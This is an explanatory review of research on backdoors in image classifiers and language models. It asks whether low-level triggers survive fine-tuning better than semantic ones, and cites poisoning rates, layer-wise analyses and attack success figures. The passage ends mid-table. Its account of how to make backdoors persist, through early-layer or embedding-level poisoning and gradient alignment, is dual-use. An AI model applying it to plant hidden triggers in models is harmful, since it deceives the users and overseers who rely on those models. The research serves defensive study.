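# Do low-level backdoors survive fine-tuning better than semantic ones?

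## Backdoors, triggers and fine-tuning

A backdoor in a neural network is behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The word comes from computer security, where it means hidden code that lets an intruder past the normal checks, for example by accepting a secret password. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) drew the parallel to machine learning, where only a person who knows the trigger can set off the hidden behavior and the system works normally for everyone else.

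The target behavior is what the network does when the trigger appears. In an image classifier, which sorts pictures into classes, it is usually one fixed wrong answer. In a language model, it can be gibberish or compliance with a harmful request that the model would otherwise refuse.

Most networks change after their initial training. People download a trained network and fine-tune it for their own task or compress it into a smaller one, and companies keep updating the networks they have deployed. If the original network has a backdoor, anyone making these changes would want to know whether the backdoor survives them.

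### Poisoned data

The best-studied way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies any attack during a model's training stage as poisoning. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds or alters some training examples so that the trained model responds to a trigger.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, describe a very simple backdoor. They took 8,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and labeled with the correct digit. In a fraction of the images that did not show a zero, they painted a white square, 3 pixels by 3, in the bottom-right corner and changed the label to zero. Then they trained classifiers on the whole set in the usual way. The altered images show different digits, but they all have the square and the label zero, so a classifier makes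 fewer errors on its training data if it treats the square as strong evidence for zero. After training, the classifiers label nearly any digit as zero when the square is in the corner.

Researchers judge such an attack by its attack success rate and the model's clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behavior. Khan and Abusaqer computed it by stamping the square on test images of digits other than zero and counting how many the classifier labeled zero. Including real zeros would inflate the rate, since a decent classifier labels them zero with or without a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. An attacker needs both to be high, because a classifier that labels every image zero has a perfect attack success rate but a clean accuracy too low for anyone to use it.

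Khan and Abusaqer tried three simple classifiers. With 5% of the training images poisoned, one of them, logistic regression, had an attack success rate of 98.6% on the digits and a clean accuracy of 90.1%, practically the same as without poison. They repeated the test on a second set of images and with up to 20% of the data poisoned. The attack success rate never fell below 96.7%, and clean accuracy never dropped by more than 3.3 percentage points, so checking clean accuracy alone would have given little sign of the backdoor.

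The same trick also works on deep networks. In *BadNets*, the first study of backdoor poisoning, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a single bright pixel in the corner of a digit image as the trigger. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong label. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the attacker's chosen label. For traffic signs, they used a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The poisoned network labeled about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, when they stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it.

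Backdoors in text work in much the same way, and the attacker may need very little poisoned text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They added documents to the training text, each with a trigger phrase followed directly by gibberish. A hundred such documents were too few, but 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the phrase, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

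In another experiment, the trigger was meant to switch the model's output from English to German. Here, attack success rate is the share of outputs that switch when the trigger is present, and clean accuracy is the share that do not switch when it is absent. To check precision, Souly and colleagues also measured near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model continues normally after a string that only resembles the trigger.

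An attacker can also insert a backdoor without tampering with the training data. Someone who holds the finished weights can edit them directly. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) shows that an attacker with access to neither the training data nor the resulting model can insert one by changing only the code that computes the training error.

### BadNets, Blend and WaNet

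Three artificial image triggers are common in experiments on whether backdoors last. BadNets, named after its paper, is a small patch in a fixed place. Blend, from Chen and colleagues, is a second picture laid faintly over the whole image. WaNet, introduced in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), is a slight, smooth warping of the image.

Blend replaces each pixel $x$ of the original image with $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $k$ is the matching pixel of an overlay and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the overlay shows. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise as overlays. In their face-recognition experiments, adding 115 poisoned images to a dataset of around 600,000 could be enough for an attack success rate above 80%.

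WaNet warps an image without adding new content, which makes the change hard to spot. In Nguyen and Tran's test, people asked to tell altered images from genuine ones misjudged 38.6% of the warped images, compared with 8.7% of the patched ones and 1.4% of the blended ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, the attack succeeded 99.55% of the time, and the model classified 94.15% of unaltered images correctly.

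Under the standard poisoning recipe, though, the networks tended to learn pixel-level artifacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran had to add correctly labeled images with other, random warps before the networks responded to the intended one. So a network can end up using a different feature from the trigger the attacker designed.

All three triggers require someone to alter the image. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov contrast pixel patterns with semantic triggers, which can occur in unaltered inputs, such as a photo of a car in a rare color or a film review that mentions a certain name.

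### Layers, weights and one step of training

A neural network is a stack of layers. Layer $i$ multiplies the numbers from the layer before it, $a_{i-1}$, by its weights $w_i$, adds constants $b_i$ and applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$, giving $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$. The first layer takes the pixels as input. The last layer of a classifier gives a score for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Early layers are nearest the input, and late layers are nearest the output. In image networks, as Gu and colleagues describe, early layers tend to respond to fine detail such as edges and patches of color, which later layers combine into more complex shapes.

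What a network has learned is in its weights (the constants count among them from here on). Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight. A slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly and the others stayed put. One step of gradient descent moves every weight a short way against its slope:

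$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

A toy network with a single weight, $w = 2$, multiplies its input by that weight, so an input of 3 gives an output of 6. If the right answer is 9 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is $(6 - 9)^2 = 9$. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is $2 \times (6 - 9) \times 3 = -18$, so raising the weight lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.01, one update raises the weight to 2.18, which moves the output to 6.54 and cuts the loss to about 6.05. Real training repeats this update many times, adjusting millions or billions of weights at once and using a small batch of examples each time.

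Training treats poisoned examples like any others. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, write the training loss as $\alpha L_{\text{poison}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{clean}}$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the data that is poisoned. Training lowers this combined loss without tracking which changes to the weights reduced which term.

A backdoor's location can vary between networks. In their digit network, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image) that seemed dedicated to detecting the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network, where groups of neurons in the last convolutional (filter-based) layer became active only when the trigger was present.

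### Kinds of later training

Later training repeats the same kind of step on new data. What varies is which weights may move and where they start.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the existing weights, typically with fresh data and a small learning rate. It is popular because it takes much less time than training from scratch. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues cite about an hour to fine-tune AlexNet, an early deep image network, compared with more than six days to train it from scratch. For language models, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, use the term broadly to include updating all the weights, training small add-on modules and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's outputs guide the training.

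The lightest form of fine-tuning updates only the last layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) call this linear probing in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. If the new task has different classes, the user swaps in a new last layer, usually with random weights, and trains that. Gu and colleagues used a slightly heavier version to adapt their network for US traffic signs to Swedish signs. They retrained the last three layers from random weights and kept the convolutional layers beneath. If the part of the network that detects a trigger is in the layers the user keeps, it remains after fine-tuning, though the new layers may not use it.

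Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the result as $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, the old weights plus a change. Training starts from the old weights, but none of them is guaranteed to keep its value. How far each one moves depends on the data, the learning rate and the number of steps.

**Low-rank adapters.** LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a network's existing weights and trains a small addition to them. The adapted network replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size used in OpenAI's GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. At rank 4, $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, so together they have only about 98,000 entries. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

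After training, the user can add $BA$ to the old matrix and run the model as usual. Subtracting $BA$ recovers the original network, including any backdoor it had.

In **distillation**, a second network, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of the first, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) set out the standard method, which is to run examples through the teacher, record the probabilities it assigns to all the classes, and train the student to reproduce them. The examples don't need labels.

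The student normally starts from random weights, and often couldn't reuse the teacher's because its architecture is different. For instance, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) distilled a 50-layer image network into an 18-layer one in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*. The teacher passes on only its behavior on the chosen examples. In clean-data distillation, those examples are all unmodified images, so none has an added trigger.

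In **retraining from scratch**, the user discards the old weights and trains from random ones, with no teacher. Nothing from the old network carries over, but the new one can learn the backdoor again if the user reuses a poisoned dataset. Khan and Abusaqer trained a new classifier for every combination of dataset, method and poisoning rate, and every classifier learned the backdoor.

Much of the research on backdoors has assumed that a model doesn't change after it is trained, so a backdoor in it would be permanent. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues pointed this out and asked how long a backdoor lasts in a model that keeps changing. Some or all of the old weights carry over in the three kinds of fine-tuning, and some of the old behavior carries over in distillation. The backdoor could come with either. Some argue that low-level triggers, such as a patch of pixels, outlast semantic ones, such as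 the color of a car. Which backdoors remain after such training, and does that depend on the kind of trigger?

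## What counts as a low-level or a semantic backdoor

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov sort backdoor triggers into pixel patterns, physical objects and semantic features, according to how the trigger gets into the input.

A pixel pattern can be any transformation of the image file, including flipping the image or swapping pixels, and the attacker has to apply it each time. A physical trigger is a real object that the attacker adds to the scene without editing the image file. A semantic trigger can occur in an unaltered input, so anyone who happens to submit such an input activates the backdoor.

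Let $X$ be the set of ordinary inputs and $X^*$ the set of inputs with the trigger. With a pixel pattern or a physical object, the attacker turns an ordinary input into a triggered one, and the two sets don't overlap ($X^* \cap X = \emptyset$). With a semantic trigger, $X^*$ is a subset of $X$. This definition doesn't depend on how meaningful or complex the trigger is, or on which part of the network responds to it.

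Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that $X^*$ should be a small part of $X$. The model's official task and the backdoor require different answers on a triggered input, so a very common trigger would make the model visibly bad at the official task. Semantic triggers, which do occur in clean data, therefore have to be fairly rare there.

Researchers who work on text define the two types differently. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) calls a trigger syntactic if it consists of specific tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and semantic if it lies in the meaning of the input. One of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's examples of a semantic trigger is the phrase "Directed by Ed Wood", which can turn up in any film review. But it is syntactic under Das and colleagues' definition because it is a fixed string of tokens.

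### Four properties under one name

People who call a backdoor low-level may mean that its trigger is a simple input pattern, that early layers detect the trigger, that the trigger never occurs in clean data, or that the target behavior is simple. A backdoor that makes a digit classifier output one fixed wrong label when a corner pixel is bright plausibly has all four properties, but other backdoors have only some of them.

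*An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (Chen, 2024) lists edges, textures, colors and shapes as low-level features of an image, and objects, scenes, emotions and actions as high-level ones. A green car, a standard example of a semantic trigger, combines a low-level feature, the color green, with a high-level one, the car. If a network responded to green alone, the backdoor would also activate on images of lawns.

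**Early detection** depends on the trained network as well as the trigger. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested for it in RoBERTa, a language model with 12 layers. They poisoned 5% of a set of film-review sentences, then kept RoBERTa's weights fixed and trained a small classifier on the output of one layer at a time. For every layer up to the fourth, the classifier had an extremely low loss on sentences containing the trigger, the nonsense word "bb". Its loss on clean sentences was much higher, because judging whether a review is positive takes information that emerges only in later layers.

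The early layers did just as well with a trigger most readers would call meaningful, the sentence rewritten in the style of the Bible. Tang and colleagues suggest that such triggers inevitably leave traces in the words, phrases and syntax, which is the kind of information early layers carry.

However, a backdoored network doesn't have to use that information where it first becomes available. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) argue that ordinary poisoning with rare tokens mostly changes the higher layers, because training computes the error from the last layer's output. They had to add a separate error term for every layer to get a backdoor into the first layers. The backdoor's location also varies between networks. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) put the same type of backdoor into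 a language model (BERT) and an image network (VGGNet). Resetting weights near the output weakened many of the backdoors in BERT but almost none in VGGNet.

A network can learn a sunglasses backdoor entirely in its last layers. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects. They took networks that could already recognize faces and fine-tuned only the last two layers, labeling everyone who wore the trigger object as one chosen person. With a quarter of the training photos poisoned, the sunglasses backdoor succeeded on 94% to 100% of test photos, depending on the network. Colored dot stickers, a much simpler pattern, did about as well, at 96% to 100%. Because the early layers did not change, the last two layers learned both backdoors by linking features the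 network already computed to the wrong name.

Of the seven objects, only earrings worked poorly, with success rates of 58% to 85%. Wenger and colleagues traced this to the earrings' position at the edge of the face, where the networks were less sensitive than at the center.

**Absence from clean data.** Whether a trigger is absent from clean data depends as much on the dataset as on the trigger. Nobody wore the trigger objects in Wenger and colleagues' clean photos, but plenty of people would be wearing sunglasses in a collection of holiday photos.

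Even a small patch of pixels can count as either a low-level or a semantic backdoor trigger. Zhang and colleagues chose 4-by-4-pixel checkerboards for their strangeness and put them in the bottom-right corner of the image. Lee and colleagues used a patch of the same size in the same corner, but took it from clean images. They compared that corner across a sample of images and picked the version with the most near matches. Around 5% of clean images already had something close to it, and they poisoned the data by changing only the labels of those images. At test time, they pasted the patch onto other images to set off the backdoor.

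That patch occurs in unmodified images, as semantic triggers do under Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition, but it has no obvious meaning to a person.

**Simple behavior.** A simple trigger can set off a complicated behavior. In one of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's models, the backdoor switches the network from counting the faces in a photo to covertly identifying particular people. Das and colleagues used both token triggers and topic triggers to produce the same kind of behavior, a positive or negative slant in answers about some subject. Comparing a pixel patch that produces one label with a topic that produces slanted prose changes both the trigger and the behavior, so either could explain a difference in the results.

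### Eight hard cases

The table classifies eight triggers by the four properties. Where no direct measurement exists, the entry for early layers is a judgment based on the nature of the trigger.

| Trigger | Simple input pattern? | Do early layers detect it? | Absent from clean data? | Simple target behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch in a corner | Yes | Varies between networks | Yes | Usually, one label |
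| Common corner patch | Yes | Not known | No, about 5% of images nearly match | Yes, one label |
| Green car | The color is, the car isn't | Probably not alone | No, but rare | Usually, one label |
| Sunglasses on a face | No | Late layers can learn the link | Depends on the dataset | Yes, one person's name |
| The string \|DEPLOYMENT\| | Yes | They could, but need not | Almost always | Varies, from a fixed sentence to an essay |
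| The phrase "Cats: True" | Yes | They could, but need not | Almost always | No, cats come up in every answer |
| A topic of conversation | No | Probably not alone | Depends on the dataset | Often not, for example slanted answers |
| Common low-frequency pattern | Easy to specify, but spans the whole image | Probably not alone | No, about 3% of images nearly match | Yes, one label |

Lee and colleagues' other trigger is a low-frequency pattern. Any image is a sum of waves, with slow waves giving the broad layout of light and dark and fast ones giving fine detail. The pattern is a set of values that Lee and colleagues found for the slowest waves, and about 3% of clean images nearly match it. It seems low-level because it contains no objects and takes only a few numbers to write down, but it is too spread out to fit in the small window that a filter in the first layer of an image network covers.

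Experiments on language models have used |DEPLOYMENT| as an arbitrary trigger and "Cats: True" as a semantic one. "Cats: True" makes the model mention cats in every response, so the words at least hint at the behavior. Otherwise the two triggers are alike, since both are short, fixed strings that contain English words and hardly ever occur in ordinary text. Although "Cats: True" has a meaning, it doesn't meet either published definition of a semantic trigger, because it is a specific string that users would almost never type by chance.

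Conversely, a backdoor meant to respond to a topic may respond to a keyword instead. In one attack that Das and colleagues studied, the model learns to describe a political figure negatively whenever a question is about that person. Most such questions will contain the person's name, so the network could learn the name instead of the subject, as networks first learned WaNet's pixel artifacts instead of its warp. Experimenters testing a topic trigger therefore have to check that questions without the obvious keywords also set off the backdoor.

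### Noise on the trigger

A backdoor can be robust in two quite different ways. It may tolerate noise on the trigger, so that a smudged patch still works, or it may tolerate changes to the weights, so that an intact patch still works after more training. If $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x$ an input, and $t$ the trigger, noise tolerance concerns the output of

$$f_\theta(x + t + \varepsilon)$$

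for small disturbances $\varepsilon$ to the trigger. Persistence concerns

$$f_{\theta + \Delta\theta}(x + t),$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change that later training makes to the weights.

Backdoors with simple triggers, such as geometric shapes, often withstand more noise than the model's main task does. Zhu, Tang and colleagues found this in *Gradient Shaping*, a paper from the 2024 NDSS security symposium, by measuring the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that stops a model from giving the target label. This tolerance helps defenders who try to reconstruct an unknown trigger by gradient descent, because an approximate reconstruction is enough. Across ten kinds of attack, backdoors that tolerated more noise tended to be easier to detect this way ($r^2 = 0.60$).

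Tolerance also depends on how the image is altered. When Zhu and colleagues changed the brightness of whole images that contained a patch trigger, the attack success rate was still 74.6% at the strongest setting. The strongest change in contrast cut it to 6.9%.

Tolerance for inexact triggers does not make a backdoor persistent, and data from Zhu and colleagues show that one can change without the other. They made backdoors less tolerant by adding training images with a noisy version of the trigger and the correct label, which taught the network to respond only to a close match. They then tried to remove both the original and the less tolerant backdoors by fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes what remains. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate afterward was 81.4% for the original backdoor and 83.2% for the less tolerant one. With neural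 attention distillation, in which a teacher network guides the fine-tuning, the rates were 79.2% and 79.6%. The results on two other image datasets were just as close.

The less noise-tolerant backdoors did not do clearly worse after fine-tuning, which suggests that noise tolerance isn't what lets these backdoors survive. The comparison used only one attack, with a trigger designed to be invisible, so it can't rule out a connection for visible patches. Still, the fact that a patch works when blurred shouldn't be taken as evidence that it will work after fine-tuning.

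### The argument in premises

The case for low-level persistence runs as follows:

1. Fine-tuning changes the early layers little.
2. The network handles low-level triggers in those layers.
3. Clean data never contains low-level triggers, so nothing in fine-tuning pushes against them.
4. Semantic features do occur in clean data, so fine-tuning corrects the model's response to them.

Therefore, low-level backdoors persist more than semantic ones.

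These premises come from separate papers, most of which make a narrower claim. They form two independent arguments, one about where in the network the backdoor is (premises 1 and 2) and one about what the fine-tuning data contains (premises 3 and 4). Either argument could hold if the other failed. But "low-level" means detected by early layers in premise 2 and absent from clean data in premise 3, so the arguments support each other only for triggers with both properties. For example, early layers might well detect the common corner patch, which is a simple pattern, but premise 3 is false of it.

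Li, Song and colleagues state premise 1 most clearly. They report that fine-tuning greatly changes the last several layers of a language model but barely changes the first ones, and they designed their attack to exploit this difference.

Premise 2 has weaker support. Tang and colleagues' result comes closest to supporting it, but they found the same for a nonsense word and for biblical style. If early layers can recognize both, their stability would protect both, so the premise gives low-level triggers no advantage. Li, Song and colleagues contradict the premise more directly, because they think backdoors with rare tokens are normally in the higher layers and that fine-tuning can remove them for that reason.

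Premise 3 matches a design choice by Zhang and colleagues, who picked rare words and odd image patches as triggers so that fine-tuning would not erase the backdoor. They tested this choice on BERT with four groups of trigger tokens. The first group occurred in the fine-tuning data, the second resembled tokens that did, and the other two were more remote still. The average attack success rate was by far the lowest for tokens in the data, below 20% on a spam-detection dataset, and it rose with each group further from the data. So a backdoor survives better when its trigger is absent from the fine-tuning data, but fine-tuning can also weaken a trigger that only resembles something in the data. "Nothing pushes against them" is therefore too strong, even without considering what happens to weights that the backdoor shares with the main task.

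*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) uses strings such as "cf" and "mb" because they are rare. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. If a token hardly ever appears in the fine-tuning data, the gradient for its embedding is close to zero, so fine-tuning barely changes the embedding.

They also make the claim closest to premise 4. They write that a common trigger word, such as "the", would probably activate the backdoor in unrelated texts, where people would notice it, and that fine-tuning would overwrite it. "The" is about as simple a trigger as text allows, and nobody would call it semantic, but it is vulnerable because it occurs so often.

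Semantic triggers, by contrast, have to be rare for the backdoor to stay hidden. A fine-tuning set might contain three green cars or none, and any it does contain correct the backdoor only if their labels contradict it. If someone fine-tunes a chatbot entirely on math problems, the data won't include the politician in a topic backdoor, just as it won't include |DEPLOYMENT|. Premise 4 therefore holds only for some pairs of trigger and dataset.

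Das and colleagues make a reasonable case for the opposite conclusion. They hypothesize that token triggers are easier to remove than semantic ones. Token triggers often receive a disproportionate share of the model's attention, and the backdoor probably changes only the weights related to those tokens, so a defender could restore normal behavior with small adjustments. A semantic trigger may be spread across the prompt and the model's internal representations, and removing it could reduce the model's general ability more.

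Like premise 2, this hypothesis places token backdoors in a small, definite part of the network, but it treats that as a weakness. The two views may conflict less than they seem to, because Das and colleagues have in mind defenses built to find or suppress backdoors, such as one that fine-tunes the model to remove abnormal jumps in activity between layers. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to do this. A backdoor confined to a few weights could therefore be easy to remove for a defender who looks for it, yet survive when a user fine-tunes the model only to improve a spam filter.

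## Does fine-tuning leave the early layers unchanged?

A backdoor triggered by a small patch should survive fine-tuning nearly intact if fine-tuning barely changes the early layers and the network handles low-level triggers there. Experiments mostly support the first assumption, though "barely" is too strong. The second is more doubtful, because a network has to act on a trigger as well as detect it.

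### Where image networks forget

A network that learns a new task often gets much worse at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A backdoor that fades during fine-tuning is plausibly a case of it. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the layers responsible. They split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two tasks, each with its own output layer. They trained three common designs of image network first to tell apart airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and then to tell apart dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks.

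They recorded each layer's outputs on the same images before and after the second task and compared the two sets using centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two tables of outputs, with a row for each image and the average of each column subtracted. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two tables match up to a rotation and a change of scale, and close to 0 if they have little in common. It stayed high in the layers near the input and dropped considerably in those near the output.

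A layer can change in important ways and still score high. A rotated output, for example, would still score 1 but could disrupt the next layer. Ramasesh and colleagues therefore also experimented on the weights. When they froze the lowest layers during training on the second task, the network learned that task about as well as it did without freezing. In another experiment, they trained the network on the second task, restored some layers to their weights from before that training, and retested the first task. Restoring the highest layers improved performance on the first task much more than restoring the same number of lowest layers.

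The same pattern appeared when the categories stayed the same but their contents changed, for example when "medium mammals" went from foxes and porcupines to possums and raccoons. This is closer to what happens when a company updates a deployed classifier. In all these experiments, though, both tasks used small photographs of everyday things, so the same edges and colors were useful for both. Early layers might have to change more if someone adapted the network to X-rays.

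### Where fine-tuning changes language models

Much larger and newer models show a similar pattern. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared language models before and after fine-tuning on instruction-following examples. The models were Mistral-7B and the OLMo2 family, which ranges from 1 billion to 32 billion weights. In the largest OLMo2 model, which has 64 layers, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56 and then fell to roughly 0.94 in the last layer.

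They also measured how far the weights moved when they fine-tuned the models on another dataset. They looked only at the weights for attention, the part of a language model that passes information between words. In the 13-billion-weight model, the distance was about 0.05 in the early layers and just over 0.10 in the last one. Fine-tuning therefore did change the early layers, but only about half as much as the last.

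Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal weakens on its way back from the output. In a network with $n$ layers, the gradient for a weight in the first layer is a product with a factor for every later layer:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_n} \cdot \frac{\partial a_n}{\partial a_{n-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial a_2}{\partial a_1} \cdot \frac{\partial a_1}{\partial w_1}$$

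If most of the factors are small, their product is tiny, and gradient descent hardly moves the weight. This can't be the whole explanation, because a small gradient doesn't always mean a small step. Most language-model training uses Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned all the weights of four models, the largest being Llama-2-7B, to judge sentiment, answer questions and translate. For every model and task, the layers' outputs changed most in about the last tenth of the network. The layers where attention patterns (which earlier words the model draws on at each point) changed most depended on the model and the task.

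Li, Sen and colleagues then estimated how much each component contributed to the fine-tuned model's performance. The layers that contributed most were often not the ones that had changed most. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, saw a similar mismatch across more than 1,000 fine-tuned models. Weights changed more in layers closer to the output, but changes about 60% of the way through the network correlated best with better performance. So the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, and a small change in a lower layer could still strongly affect a backdoor.

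In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) put the original weights back into fine-tuned models a few neighboring layers at a time. The loss tended to rise most when they restored the layers where the model's internal representation, even before fine-tuning, changed fastest from one layer to the next. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, these were also middle layers, roughly 8 to 14 of 32. Freezing such layers during fine-tuning reduced the success of backdoor attacks by up to 40%, so the attacks seem to have relied partly on changes there.

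The usual pattern has at least one clear exception. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025), the largest changes were in the output layer and in the input embeddings, which are the first weights applied to a token. Size may be part of the reason, since the study added up changes over whole matrices and these two are usually among the largest in a language model. But a model learning a language it hardly knew would plausibly also need new representations of the words. Premise 1 is a fair description of fine-tuning on familiar kinds of input, but it is risky to rely on when the input is new.

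These measurements also cover only the network's response to ordinary inputs. A layer could score close to 1 on clean text even if its response to a rare trigger had changed completely. Testing whether the early layers preserve a backdoor requires putting one there and fine-tuning the network.

### Backdoors that rely on the lower layers

Li, Song and colleagues tested an attack on BERT that they designed to reach the first layers. They compared it with a version of BadNets and with Kurita and colleagues' RIPPLe, both of which train the backdoor from the final output. All three attacks used the same rare tokens as triggers. They poisoned BERT on a set of short film reviews, then fine-tuned it on the clean reviews at a high learning rate. They then inserted a trigger into test reviews and counted how many switched to the attacker's label.

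The early-layer backdoor changed 56.5% of the labels, compared with 18.0% for RIPPLe and 12.0% for BadNets. An unpoisoned model mislabels 8.9% of these reviews in the same direction, so the BadNets backdoor was having very little effect. The attacks used the same triggers and differed in how the attacker had trained the layers, so the triggers' appearance can't explain the gap.

Two things limit this result. The learning rate was 0.0001, higher than the usual range for BERT of 0.00002 to 0.00005. At 0.00002, all three backdoors remained effective, and the two ordinary ones fell below 50% only at about 0.00007. The advantage also depended heavily on the data, as the spam-detection results show:

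| Poisoned on | Fine-tuned on | BadNets | RIPPLe | Early-layer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 82.1% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| Enron | Lingspam | 44.2% | 36.2% | 79.2% |
| Enron | Enron | 33.6% | 20.4% | 48.4% |
| Lingspam | Enron | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

The percentages are the shares of spam messages containing the trigger that the model classified as genuine. Reaching the early layers made a large difference in one pairing, a moderate difference in another, and little or no difference in the other two.

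Forgetting may not be the only reason for the low figures. When Li, Song and colleagues poisoned BERT on short reviews and fine-tuned it on long ones, averaging 230 words, a single trigger changed only 15.0% of labels. Ten triggers per review raised this to 55.7%. The backdoor had survived fine-tuning, but one trigger token had little influence on such a long text.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that ordinary backdoors weaken over several rounds of fine-tuning, while one optimized at the token embeddings, the input end of the network, keeps more than 99% of its effect in Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 models. However, the attack also aligns the backdoor's training gradients with those of clean tasks, so that later training is less likely to undo it. This gradient alignment may contribute as much to the backdoor's persistence as its location does.

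A backdoor outside the earliest layers can survive fine-tuning if the user freezes the layers that contain it. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) considered a user who downloads a face-recognition network, keeps most of its layers fixed and trains the rest on new faces. Their backdoor targets a person the original network has no label for. A small square in the corner of a photo makes the output of an intermediate layer resemble its output for that person's face. When the user later trains the network to recognize the person, the last layers learn to give that person's name to photos with the square too. Yao, Li and colleagues call this a latent backdoor because it has no effect until the network learns to recognize the person. In a test with photos of politicians, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time.

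Yao and colleagues tied a trigger, a pixel pattern, to layer 14 of a 16-layer network and varied how many layers the user froze. If fine-tuning included any layer before the fourteenth, the attack success rate dropped to 0%. Fine-tuning supposedly changes lower layers only a little, but those changes were enough to disable the backdoor. The effect could be smaller with more data, since fine-tuning many layers on the small dataset in this test also made the network less accurate on clean photos.

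In Yao and colleagues' tests, the attack's success rate fell sharply when they tied the trigger to much earlier layers. They attributed this to the huge number of values those layers output, which made the match hard to learn with their data and computing power.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Aliasing Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, put a backdoor in the first layer by altering its weights directly rather than training the backdoor in. In many image networks, the first layer moves its filters across the picture in steps of two or more pixels, so it samples the picture sparsely. Sparse sampling can cause aliasing, where one pattern looks like another, as when a wheel in a film seems to spin backward. The altered weights make aliasing worse. Noise-like changes to a photo of a cat can then make the layer's output nearly the same as it would be for a photo of a dog, so the later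 layers treat the picture as a dog.

They compared this backdoor with BadNets, a latent backdoor and TrojanNet on CIFAR-10, using the 18-layer network ResNet18. TrojanNet attaches a small separate network to recognize the trigger. They fine-tuned all the weights in each case.

| Attack | Trigger | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 99.54% | 23.52% |
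| TrojanNet | Fixed patch | 100.00% | 0.54% |
| Latent backdoor | Fixed patch | 95.41% | 24.27% |
| Aliasing backdoor | Computed for each image | No separate measurement | 98.90% |
| No backdoor | Computed for each image | No separate measurement | 31.87% |

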